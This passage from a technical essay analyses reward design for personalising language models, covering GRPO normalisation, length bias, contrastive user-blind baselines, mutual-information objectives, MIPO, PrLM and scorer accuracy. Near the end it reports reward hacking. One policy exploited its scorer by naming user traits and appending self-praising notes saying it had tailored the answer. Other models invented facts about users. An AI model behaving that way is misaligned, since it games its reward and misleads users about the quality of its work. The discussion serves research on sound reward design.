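Some systems mix the two approaches. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for the open-source GRPO code that PR² used, describes an option to subtract each group's own mean and then divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A fixed baseline still cancels in the numerator, but it changes the divisor, which falls from 0.25 to 0.15 in the two-question example. This makes all the advantages about 70% larger, much like raising the learning rate.

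Rescaling the reward can also change what a policy learns. Under group normalisation, multiplying every score for a question by a positive number $c$ has no effect, because the standard deviation scales by the same factor. RECIPE's division by $1-A_h$ would therefore cancel if there were no threshold. Without group normalisation, rescaling changes the effective weight of the KL penalty. Shen and colleagues' rescaling factor does this, so their method could change what a policy learns even though subtracting their baseline could not.

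Dividing by the standard deviation changes the scale. Liu and Chen treat this as a bias in GRPO because it gives extra weight to questions with nearly uniform scores. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

### A possible side effect on length

A fixed shift can also stop being harmless when the loss treats long and short answers differently. *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its own length $|y|$ in tokens. Suppose something lowers every advantage by the same positive amount $c$. Ignoring clipping, the shift adds this to the expected gradient:

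$$-c\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big] = -c\sum_y \frac{1}{|y|}\,\nabla\pi(y\mid x) = -c\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\Big].$$

This derivation is the same as the first, except that $1/|y|$ stays inside the sum, so the result is no longer zero. Training lowers the expected value of $1/|y|$, which it can do by making longer answers more likely. A positive shift would favour shorter answers.

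Consider a policy that writes a 100-token answer half the time and a 400-token answer the other half. With the same negative advantage, each token of the short answer gets four times as strong a push downwards as each token of the long one. On average the short answer loses probability and the long one gains it, although neither is better. Ordinary GRPO contains no such shift, because its advantages add up to zero within each group. The printed PR² formula does contain one, which for Ana's question is −2.5. (As before, the shift varies with the group's standard deviation, so the derivation applies to PR² only approximately.)

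Research on GRPO's length bias supports the same point, though this bias differs between correct and incorrect answers. Liu and Chen's team observed that dividing by length strengthens the push towards short correct answers and weakens the push away from long incorrect ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems and found that answers kept getting longer under GRPO even after the reward had levelled off. With Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead, incorrect answers were much shorter. They also found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's official formula doesn't include it.

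According to *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), GRPO favours shorter answers when all the training answers have positive advantages, and longer answers when all have negative advantages. Ana's group has only negative advantages under the printed PR² formula. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a matching result for a simpler training method that also spreads credit evenly over tokens. Models that learned from both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than models that learned only from correct ones.

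Raising the average advantage above zero, by contrast, seems to shorten answers. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that length bias is usually minor in GRPO because positive and negative contributions roughly balance. They compared GRPO with GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens and, in common setups, discards more negative examples than positive ones. Under otherwise identical settings, a vision-language model's answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. This fits the derivation, since GSPO's clipping leaves the average advantage above zero.

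Dividing by length can make training unstable even without a shift. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that training was unstable on a base model whose answers to the same question varied widely in length, but stable on a model whose answers varied less.

None of this shows that PR² suffered from a length bias. By default, Hugging Face's code divides by the total number of tokens in all the answers, not by the length of each one, as its *TRL documentation* also describes. Every token in a group then gets equal weight. The derivation still gives a small bias, now towards a larger total length. With five answers of 100 or 400 tokens, this bias is about a sixth as strong as before, and it shrinks further if the total covers many questions. Dividing by a constant removes the bias. Amirizaniani and colleagues report that PR²'s outputs became shorter during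 the first 100 steps and longer afterwards, when the models were also searching more and taking in more retrieved text.

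## The view that the contrast should test dependence on the user

A baseline that depends on the answer doesn't generally cancel out in training, unlike one that depends only on the question. For personalisation, the natural choice is the score the same answer gets from a scorer that has no information about the user (the user-blind score). Subtracting it favours answers that suit this user better than they would suit other people asking the same question.

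### The reward and its best policy

Let $u$ be the information about the user, $r(x,u,y)$ the score with that information and $r(x,y)$ the user-blind score. The reward is

$$r_\alpha(x,u,y) = r(x,u,y) - \alpha\, r(x,y),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the user-blind score to subtract. Putting this into the formula for the best policy under the penalised objective gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,u) = \frac{1}{Z(x,u)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,u)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,u,y)-\alpha\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

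The subtracted term now varies with $y$, so it no longer cancels against $Z$. If two answers get the same score for the user, their odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x,u)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x,u)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x,u)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha\,[r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)]}{\beta}\Big).$$

The answer with the lower user-blind score therefore becomes more likely relative to the other. Suppose Ana's general list and her tailored answer both score 0.67 for her, but their user-blind scores are 0.70 and 0.40. If the reference model writes nine lists for every tailored answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 reduces this to about two lists for every tailored answer. With an $\alpha$ of 1, the policy writes more than two tailored answers for every list.

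Larger values of $\alpha$ cause problems. The next table adds two answers to Ana's question, one that covers only her savings and one that is useless to everyone. The user-blind scores are invented, and the last five columns show the reward.

| Answer | Score for Ana | User-blind score | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General list | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.38 | −1.43 |
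| Tailored answer | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.53 |
| Narrow answer | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.11 | −0.12 |
| Useless answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any small positive $\alpha$ breaks the tie in favour of the tailored answer, which ranks first until $\alpha$ reaches 1.33. Then the narrow answer overtakes it, despite being half as good for Ana, because hardly anyone else would want it. Above 2.22, the useless answer earns the most. The odd answers gain probability even before the ranking changes. If the reference model writes all four equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy writes the narrow answer 9% of the time when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 28% when it is 1.

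The safe range also depends on the question. Some advice is good for nearly everyone who wants to change jobs, such as signing the new contract before resigning. An answer built on such advice might score 0.9 both for Ana and without her. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.44, that answer loses to one that scores 0.5 for her and 0 without her. The subtraction penalizes an answer for being useful to other people, even when a generic answer is the right one.

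Testing dependence on the user is also difficult in practice, because a LaMP-QA rubric is specific to one asker and has no user-blind version. Developers would have to write a second rubric from the question alone, or borrow the rubrics of people with similar questions, and then run a second round of judgements. Most published methods avoid this by using a language model's own probabilities as the scores.

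### Dull replies in conversation models

The idea of subtracting a context-free score is older than today's chatbots. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) used it in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* to try to stop conversation models from replying "I don't know" to almost anything. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains why models trained to imitate people do this. Dull replies are more alike than interesting ones. A model might give "I don't know" a probability of 5% and fifty good replies 1% each. A good reply is then ten times as likely overall, but the single most likely reply is still "I don't know".

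Their remedy is to choose the reply $T$ to a message $S$ that maximises

$$\log p(T\mid S) - \alpha \log p(T),$$

where $p(T)$ is the probability of the reply without the message. (They write the weight as $\lambda$.) Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.05 after this message and 0.04 in general, while a specific reply has 0.01 and 0.0001. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the dull reply gets −1.39 and the specific one gets 0.

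Bayes' rule shows what the subtraction does:

$$\log p(T\mid S) - \alpha\log p(T) = (1-\alpha)\log p(T\mid S) + \alpha\log p(S\mid T) - \alpha \log p(S).$$

The last term is the same for every reply. The first favours replies that are plausible after the message, and the second favours replies that make the message easier to guess. When $\alpha$ is 1, only the second term affects the ranking, and when $\alpha$ is above 1, plausibility lowers a reply's score. Li and colleagues warn that the subtracted term penalises fluent replies as well as dull ones and can produce ungrammatical text, though in theory this shouldn't happen when $\alpha$ is below 1.

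The same step works for a policy trained on a user's context. If the reference model's log-probabilities serve as the scores, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the average over users, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,u) \;\propto\; p(y\mid x,u)^{\,1+(1-\alpha)/\beta}\; p(u\mid x,y)^{\,\alpha/\beta}.$$

The 1 in the first exponent comes from the KL penalty, which keeps the policy fluent at $\alpha=1$, where the reward itself no longer favours plausible text. Once $\alpha$ exceeds $1+\beta$ (1.1 when $\beta=0.1$), the exponent turns negative, and the policy gives more probability to the less plausible of two answers that identify the user equally well.

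According to *Teaching Machines to Converse*, the objective clearly reduced generic replies and improved both human ratings and overlap with real replies. However, *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) reports that it often failed to make replies more informative or engaging, and attributes this to the term $p(S\mid T)$. A reply can easily raise this probability by repeating parts of the message.

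### Turning up the weight at generation time

Developers can apply the same subtraction without any training, which gives some idea of what a heavily contrastive policy would write. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, run a model twice for each token, once with the user's context $u$ and once without it, and choose the next token from the scores

$$(1+\lambda)\log p(y_t\mid x,u,y_{<t}) - \lambda\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

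Setting $\lambda$ to 0 leaves the model alone, and −1 removes the effect of the context. The weights are those of the best policy above with $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=1/\beta$, except that steering applies them one token at a time. (He and colleagues also print a formula for whole texts, with an exponent of $\lambda$ where the token rule implies $1+\lambda$.)

They asked Llama 2 to explain Newton's second law to someone who said "I am a toddler". At a setting of −1, the model gave the equation $F=ma$ and described two cars of different mass. At 0, it called the law a secret code and described pushing a toy car. At 3, it wrote "WOWZA!" and acted out giggling, bouncing the reader on its knee and chasing a toy. Another user liked comedies and asked about *Blade Runner 2049*, which is not a comedy. At the strongest setting, the model looked for jokes in the film and praised one actor's campy delivery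 as comic relief.

Fifteen people rated 70 such film descriptions, and their ratings for personalisation rose with $\lambda$ (a rank correlation of 0.67). This shows that $\lambda$ controls how personal the text seems. It is little help in deciding how high to set $\lambda$, because the raters didn't judge whether the descriptions were accurate or useful.

Related methods use the same difference. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) compares a model tuned to one user with the untuned model, and favours tokens to which the tuned model assigns a much higher probability. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which compares a strong model with a weak one, describes two problems with using the difference alone. An implausible token can get a high score if the weak model assigns it an even lower probability, and an obviously correct token can get a low score because both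 models assign it a high probability.

Its remedy is to consider only tokens whose probability under the strong model is at least some fraction of the top token's. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds the same threshold to a formula that contrasts the model with and without the prompt, and notes that the result can no longer be interpreted as a probability but works well in practice. A training reward could include a similar floor. If Ana's answers had to score at least 0.5 on her rubric before the subtraction could help them, neither the narrow answer nor the useless one could win at any $\alpha$.

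### Mutual information as a reward

When $\alpha$ is 1 and the scores are the policy's own log-probabilities, the average reward is the conditional mutual information between answers and users:

$$I(Y;U\mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x,u)}{p(y\mid x)}\right].$$

It measures how much an answer reveals about who asked. If a policy gives both Ana and Tom the general list, the answer reveals nothing and the value is zero. If the two users are equally common and the policy always gives Ana the comparison and Tom the diagnosis, each answer has probability 1 for its own user and 1/2 overall. The value is then $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which is the maximum for two such users.

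But a policy that gives Ana the diagnosis and Tom the comparison also reaches 0.69, as does one that greets Ana with "Hello" and Tom with "Hi" and then gives both the list. Mutual information measures whether answers depend on the user, not whether they suit the user. Any tendency to match the right answer to the right person must come from elsewhere, usually the model's existing abilities.

This indifference is harmless in some tasks. *UpSkill* (2026) rewards a model for writing distinct solutions under different numbered "skills", and it doesn't matter which number goes with which approach. Because it uses few skills, it can also compute $p(y\mid x)$ exactly by averaging over all of them at every token, whereas a developer with thousands of users would have to approximate it.

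Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, use the measure to teach a model to follow written principles. They call their method SAMI. A language model first writes principles and their opposites, which SAMI combines into short "constitutions". The model in training then answers each question under several constitutions, and SAMI computes the probability of every answer under every constitution. Training makes each answer most probable under the constitution that produced it. This raises a lower bound on the mutual information,

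$$I(Y;C\mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\pi(y_j\mid x,c_k)}\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of constitutions. Each fraction is at most $N$, so the bound can't exceed $\log N$. The full objective adds a matching term that compares different answers under one constitution.

SAMI doesn't use labelled answers. Fränken and colleagues assume that the starting model already links principles to behaviour, if only weakly, and SAMI strengthens the link. GPT-4 preferred Mistral-7B after three rounds of training to the original on 66% of helpfulness questions and 77% of harmlessness questions. Against Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, the trained model won 54% and 57%. Llama 3 70B, a larger model, had similar win rates of up to 67% on principles it hadn't seen in training and 68% on those it had. The judge chose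 the answer that followed the principles better, which is close to what the objective rewards.

Optimizing the objective too far produces gibberish. Fränken and colleagues limit this by taking only a few training steps in the early rounds, and they report that a KL penalty didn't help in initial tests. *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024), a follow-up on Llama 3.1 8B, found that SAMI beat DPO in 57.5% of comparisons of how well the trained models followed principles. The training answers in that trial came from a stronger, instruction-tuned model, after an attempt to have the base model write its own.

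*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a good instruction with a bad one instead of leaving the instruction out. Its method, DLMA, scores an answer by how much more likely it is when the model is prompted to follow strict ethical rules than when it is prompted to ignore them. The model writes one answer under each prompt, and the difference between the two answers' scores sets the margin DPO aims for. On a set of safety questions, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained this way won 30% and lost 17% of comparisons with a version without the scores.

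DLMA's developers know in advance which prompt should produce the better answer, so the contrast has a known direction. Personalisation has no equivalent pair of prompts, because Ana has no opposite whose answers would be bad for everyone.

### MIPO: training on answers with and without the user

Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing mutual information between user-contexts and responses improves LLM personalization*, turn the contrast into ordinary DPO training data. For each question $x$ and user context $c$, their method, Mutual Information Preference Optimization (MIPO), takes three steps:

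1. The starting model writes a "chosen" answer from the question and the context.
2. It writes a "rejected" answer from the question alone, or from the question and another user's context.
3. DPO trains the model to prefer the chosen answer when it sees the question and the right context.

One of their examples is a request to explain random variables, which might come from a PhD mathematician or a seventh grader. The method assumes that an answer written with the context is usually better for that user, so it needs no human labels or judge, but some pairs will have the worse answer marked as preferred. Unlike IAP, MIPO directly lowers the probability of the answer written without the context.

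DPO on these pairs learns the with-minus-without difference. Suppose someone shows us two answers and asks which was the chosen one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it was $y_1$ and not $y_2$ are

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x,c)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x,c)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}.$$

The logarithm of these odds is the difference between two scores of the form

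$$r^*(x,c,y) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when its score differences match the log-odds in the data, so it recovers $r^*$ up to a constant for each question and context. DPO uses the same loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. With unlimited data and training, it would therefore reach

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]^{1/\beta}.$$

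Nam and colleagues point out that the starting model determines this reward, so MIPO doesn't maximise mutual information under the policy it is training. That is an advantage for personalisation. If the starting model gives a comparison of options a higher probability for Ana than for Tom, swapping their answers lowers the reward but would leave the policy's own mutual information unchanged.

They print the objective without $\beta$, which hides how extreme the optimal policy can be. At 0.1, a common DPO setting, the exponent is 10, which corresponds to context steering with a $\lambda$ of 10. At a $\lambda$ of only 3, He and colleagues' answer for a toddler already contained more giggling than physics. MIPO presumably stays coherent because training on a limited number of pairs stops well short of that optimum.

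#### Results on three datasets

They trained five instruction-tuned models and tested them on three datasets. Community Alignment and PRISM contain real people's choices between answers, and GPT-4o inferred each person's general preferences from those choices. Multifaceted Bench attaches synthetic preferences to existing instructions. A larger model from the same family scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of questions on which MIPO's answer beat or tied with the answer the person had chosen, or GPT-4o's answer on Multifaceted Bench. The figures in brackets are for the untrained model when its prompt includes the preferences and asks it to personalise.

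| Model | Community Alignment | PRISM | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 93.7 (78.0) | 80.9 (72.2) | 93.3 (79.8) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.3 (78.0) | 81.6 (76.8) | 94.8 (83.3) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78.8 (63.5) | 56.5 (39.2) | 74.6 (39.3) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.3 (76.0) | 59.8 (49.5) | 74.6 (63.1) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5 (78.5) | 58.8 (58.3) | 73.8 (70.2) |

MIPO beats prompting in every cell. In two cells, the reported version was trained against answers for other users, which did slightly better there. The gains are large on the small models but only 0.5 to 3.6 points on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 200, 194 and 84 questions, so the gains at 7B amount to six, one and three extra wins or ties. These 7B gains come from a single run and could easily be luck.

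Small models may be gaining something more basic than personalisation. In a separate trial on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, Nam and colleagues used answers to random, unrelated prompts as the rejected answers. Average accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.8% on the smallest Llama and from 87.9% to 88.8% on the largest Qwen. A weak model apparently benefits from any training that makes its answers depend more on the prompt, whether or not the prompt describes a person.

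The judge's instructions also favour MIPO. They reserve the lowest mark for a "general" response, which is almost exactly what MIPO trains against, and they don't mention accuracy. Nam and colleagues also count ties as successes, which makes the results look better still. They report that their judges agree with people's choices at least 91% of the time, but without ties agreement is between 63% and 78%. Qwen2.5 3B, which they tested as a judge but didn't use for the final marks, gave nearly everything in Community Alignment a 5, so it agreed with people 100% of the time counting ties and 6% without them.

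#### Other ways to use the same quantity

The next table shows results averaged over the three datasets. "Judge" means reinforcement learning on scores from a frozen copy of the same model, and "InfoNCE" is SAMI's lower bound with two contexts.

| Model | Prompting | Imitating the chosen answers | PPO on mutual information | PPO on judge | PPO on both | InfoNCE | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
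| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.6 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 73.6 | 77.7 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.4 | 84.4 | 78.6 | 86.9 | 82.9 | 86.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.3 | 45.1 | 36.3 | 34.5 | 37.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.9 | 61.1 | 63.3 | 65.5 | 66.1 | 65.0 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0 | 69.6 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 76.3 | 71.1 | 71.4 |

Maximising mutual information directly with PPO gained at most two points over prompting and lost 11 points on the smallest Qwen. This may be because the policy can raise mutual information through any consistent difference between the answers it gives different users, useful or not. The estimate of $p(y\mid x)$ is also rough. InfoNCE did better, perhaps because its bound can't exceed 0.69 with two contexts, so the policy gains little from ever stranger answers.

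On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, PPO on both rewards came first on all three datasets, five points ahead of MIPO on average. The judge presumably rewards fit, which mutual information does not, provided the judge can tell answers apart. The judge's reward made the smallest Qwen much worse. The Llama 3B result for PPO on both rewards is unreliable because each of its three published figures also appears elsewhere in the same table, under another model or method.

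Nam and colleagues also checked whether MIPO makes answers more alike, using self-BLEU, which measures how many short phrases a model's answers share. MIPO lowered this overlap in 11 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, while training models to imitate the chosen answers raised it in 11. The largest drops were on Multifaceted Bench, where the same question appears with several different preferences. Overlap there fell from 0.55 to 0.42 for the smallest Qwen model but only from 0.575 to 0.570 for the largest. Less overlap on such a dataset probably means answers vary more with the user, which is the method's aim.

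One example shows the good and bad sides of this. A user who cares about dietary needs, cultural tastes and health asked why someone in a dialogue had decided to join a colleague for a salad. The untrained Llama 3B misread the question and named the coffee shop as the cause. The MIPO version gave four reasons that looked sensible, though one was that the speaker might have a cultural preference for salads. Three of its headings closely echoed the user's own list, which makes the user easy to identify.

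### PrLM: a scorer that never sees the profile

*PrLM* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one of the two systems that inspired IAP's contrast, trains a separate scorer on similar pairs. The researchers had a language model write 5,000 pairs of answers, one with records from the user's profile and one from the request alone. They then used the Bradley–Terry loss to train BERT, a small text-reading model, to score the answer written with the profile records higher.

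They used this scorer to train a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO. The model reads five records from the profile, reasons about them and then answers. Its reward is

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{think}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{personal}}.$$

The first term measures word overlap with what the user actually wrote, the second checks that the model reasoned before answering, and the third is BERT's score. Training used only 500 examples, with four outputs for each.

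BERT reads the request and the answer but not the profile. By the argument used for MIPO's pairs, the best such scorer would learn

$$r_{\text{personal}}(x,y) = \log\frac{\mathbb{E}_u\big[p(y\mid x,u)\big]}{p(y\mid x)} + \text{constant},$$

where the average is over everyone who might make that request. It can learn what personalised text looks like, but not whether the text fits this user. If models with profiles write comparisons for people like Ana and diagnoses for people like Tom, while a model without one writes lists, BERT should score the comparison and the diagnosis equally highly. Ana would get the same bonus for Tom's answer as for her own.

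The problem is milder in PrLM's tasks because the request often contains the user's own writing. The model writes a headline for a news article, a title for a scholar's abstract or a paraphrase of a tweet. The overlap term also rewards fit to the user, because it compares the output with that user's real text. The word-overlap scores below (ROUGE-1, out of 100) show how much the profile mattered.

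| Setting | Headlines | Paper titles | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no profile | 1.3 | 25.2 | 26.8 |
| Untrained model, best retrieval method | 9.9 | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| PrLM's model, no profile | 3.2 | 34.4 | 34.5 |
| PrLM's model, with profile | 12.0 | 36.7 | 36.0 |

PrLM performs best on all three tasks, though its lead was smaller in a trial without the personalisation reward. But on titles and tweets, the trained model with no profile beats the untrained model with the best-chosen records. Most of the improvement on those two tasks seems to come from learning how titles and tweets usually look, which helps every user. The profile accounts for most of the score only on headlines.

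### When dependence on the user is unwelcome

Language models already tend to overuse what they know about people. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that models gave more attention to stored memories about the user than to the question, even after adjusting for length. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was asked about the time value of money and brought up the user's inheritance, dead grandparent and stress. These details would raise the answer's probability with the user's profile relative to its probability without it, so a reward for dependence would encourage them.

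Models also invent things about their users. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave 12 models a few facts about a person and had a judge check 143,616 claims in their personalised output. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims went beyond the evidence. If Ana mentions a child and an answer assumes she is a single mother, that answer depends on her profile but may be wrong.

Several methods guard against this by giving the contrast a smaller role. *COPE* (2026) multiplies a personalisation score by a score for completing the task, so an answer that fails the task earns nothing however personal it is. With subtraction, that answer could still score well by being unpopular with other users. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) trains a model to write descriptions of users and finds that it must reward them both for predicting a user's behaviour and for identifying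 the user. With only the first reward, descriptions can be generic, and with only the second they can be unique but uninformative.

*Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the contrast only to reference answers that the model is trained to imitate. For each token in a reference answer, its method, PerCE, computes the log-probability with the user's information minus the log-probability without it. PerCE limits this difference to a fixed range and uses it as the token's weight in training. The contrast affects how much each token counts, but it can't reward an odd answer, because the model is still learning to copy a good one. On a benchmark of personalised writing, PerCE improved on equal weights by more than 10% on average across three models.

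Answers usually should not depend on certain facts about a user. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tries to stop answers from changing with the race or gender mentioned in a prompt. It found that Skywork, a widely used scorer, gave the same response higher scores when the prompt described a white or male user. With such a scorer, $r(x,u,y)-\alpha\,r(x,y)$ would include this bias as if it were personalisation. Developers could reduce the bias by including race and gender in both terms and the rest of the profile only in the first. At $\alpha=1$, much of the bias would then cancel, and the reward would depend mainly on the facts that developers want the answer to use.

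## The view that the scorer should be repaired first

A biased scorer biases any reward built from its scores, and subtraction removes only the part of the bias that both scores share. Subtraction also can't add information that the scores lack. Suppose a scorer's scores reflect only general quality and error, not which of two answers Ana would prefer. Subtracting one score from the other leaves a difference in general quality and two errors, with no information about what suits Ana. This suggests that developers should first build a scorer that measures how well an answer suits a user, and only then decide whether to subtract anything.

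### How noisy is a difference?

Suppose each score is a true value plus an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors in the two scores. The variance of the error in their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(e_1 - e_2) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

A single score has an error variance of $\sigma^2$. The difference is therefore noisier than one score when $\rho$ is below 0.5 and less noisy when $\rho$ is above it. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is 41% higher than that of one score.

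Subtracting one score from another cancels errors that affect both equally. If a scorer gives every long answer an extra 0.1, that bonus disappears when we subtract the same long answer's score without Ana's information from its score with it. The scores of two different answers share fewer errors, though both may be wrong if the scorer misreads the question.

Training depends on whether the better answer gets the higher reward. Suppose Ana's tailored answer is 0.2 better for her than the general list, the two are equally good for people in general, and $\sigma$ is 0.1. The table assumes that errors are normally distributed and independent between answers.

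| Reward | Correlation between the two scores' errors | Chance of ranking the tailored answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Score with Ana's information | – | 92% |
| The same, minus the score without it | 0 | 84% |
| The same, minus the score without it | 0.5 | 92% |
| The same, minus the score without it | 0.8 | 99% |

So subtraction can help a scorer that detects the 0.2 but makes large shared errors. If the scorer can't detect the 0.2, every figure in the last column falls to 50%.

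An intent-free score shared by a whole group adds no such noise, because the score and its error both cancel. The exception is IAP's shortfall, where an error in the score can change where the extra penalty begins.

Group normalisation makes a scorer that can't detect personal fit more harmful. If subtraction removes general quality, only the scorer's errors remain, and dividing by their standard deviation turns them into full-sized advantages. Random errors average out over many samples, but a systematic error, such as higher scores for answers that mention the user's job, persists and the policy learns to exploit it.

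### How well do scorers recognise personal fit?

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested this on 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the user's rubric and one that deliberately avoided it. Human annotators rated both from 1 to 5 and sent faulty answers back for rewriting. For meeting the user's needs, the answers that followed the rubric averaged about 4.9 and the others about 1.5. The gap was much smaller on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, where the answers that followed the rubric averaged at least 4.89 and the others between 4.30 and 4.72.

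A scorer passes a test case if it gives a higher score to the answer that followed the rubric. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in any domain, 75.94%, though this may be inflated because it also wrote the answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was between 65% and 71%.

None of these scorers was given the user's profile, so the results mostly show how often general good sense picks the right answer. Ma and colleagues give the example of a rubric that asks for advice on communicating with a supervisor, which a scorer might favour anyway because it is ordinary professional etiquette. Style probably helps too, since a simple classifier given only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of" picked the right answer 61% to 65% of the time, not far below some of the scorers. When Gemini 3 Flash was given the rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the main problem was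 missing information.

Adding the profile to the scorer's input, the obvious repair, lowered the accuracy of ordinary scorers. They had been trained to judge an answer to a question, and the profile consisted of ten old posts in which the user hadn't said what they wanted now. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a separate model first turned the profile into a predicted rubric. After fine-tuning on personalised comparisons, across five methods and three domains, the profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 cases with an 8-billion-parameter Llama but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

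This is awkward for a reward that subtracts the user-blind score from the score with the profile, because with an ordinary scorer the user-blind score would be the more accurate of the two.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, looked at the same weakness from the policy's side. They had Qwen2.5-7B generate 64 answers to each request with the user's profile in the prompt, then used four general scorers, which were also given the profile, to pick the best. A perfect selector would have kept finding better answers as the number of samples grew. The best of the four scorers achieved at most 23% of that gain, and on LaMP-QA it never did better than taking a single sample. A ranker with about 3 million parameters, trained to predict closeness to the user's own writing, beat all four on every dataset.

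So the policy can already write suitable answers, and reinforcement learning could make them more common if the scorer gave them high scores. The possible gain is probably smaller than it looks, because both the estimate of that gain and the ranker's training depend on word overlap with the user's text. A different overlap measure chose the same best answer in only 12% to 37% of cases, which suggests that some of the "best" answers ranked first because their wording happened to match the user's.

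IAP and PR² are better placed because their judge receives the user's rubric. On the pairs in *Personalized RewardBench*, Qwen2.5-32B, which is also LaMP-QA's judge, agreed with people about which answer was better 97.5% of the time. But its average scores for the two kinds of answer differed by only 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 for people's ratings converted to the same scale. It gave the answers that avoided the rubric 0.39, against 0.12 from people, and the other answers 0.86, against 0.97. Because it scores answers that barely address the user's points too generously, ties between generic and tailored answers should be more common.

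Greater accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't guarantee better training, however. Ma and colleagues also used PPO to train a small Qwen model against each of six scorers. The scorer with the highest average accuracy, 71%, raised the policy's average rubric score from 0.14 to 0.33. The least accurate scorer, at 54%, raised it almost as much, while two others made the policy worse. The trials used no KL penalty, so the policies were free to exploit any mistakes in the scores.

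### A scorer that writes a critique first

Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe such exploitation in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, using an ordinary Bradley–Terry scorer. The policy learned to name the user's traits and add a short note saying that the answer had taken them into account. In an example of these habits, a user asked about hotel restaurants near a robotics exhibition in Shanghai. The answer mentioned the user's Tesla, compared a restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of servo motors, and ended with praise for its own attention to the user's background.

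An intent-free baseline would probably encourage this. The baseline answer contains no such notice, so adding one lowers the similarity penalty. Adding the notice would also increase a reward for dependence on the user, since the notice makes little sense to anyone else.

The remedy of Zhu and colleagues changes both the scorer and the training data:

1. The scorer reads the question, the profile and the answer, and writes a critique with suggested improvements.
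2. It then gives marks from −5 to 5 for helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness, which count for 35%, 40% and 25% of the score.
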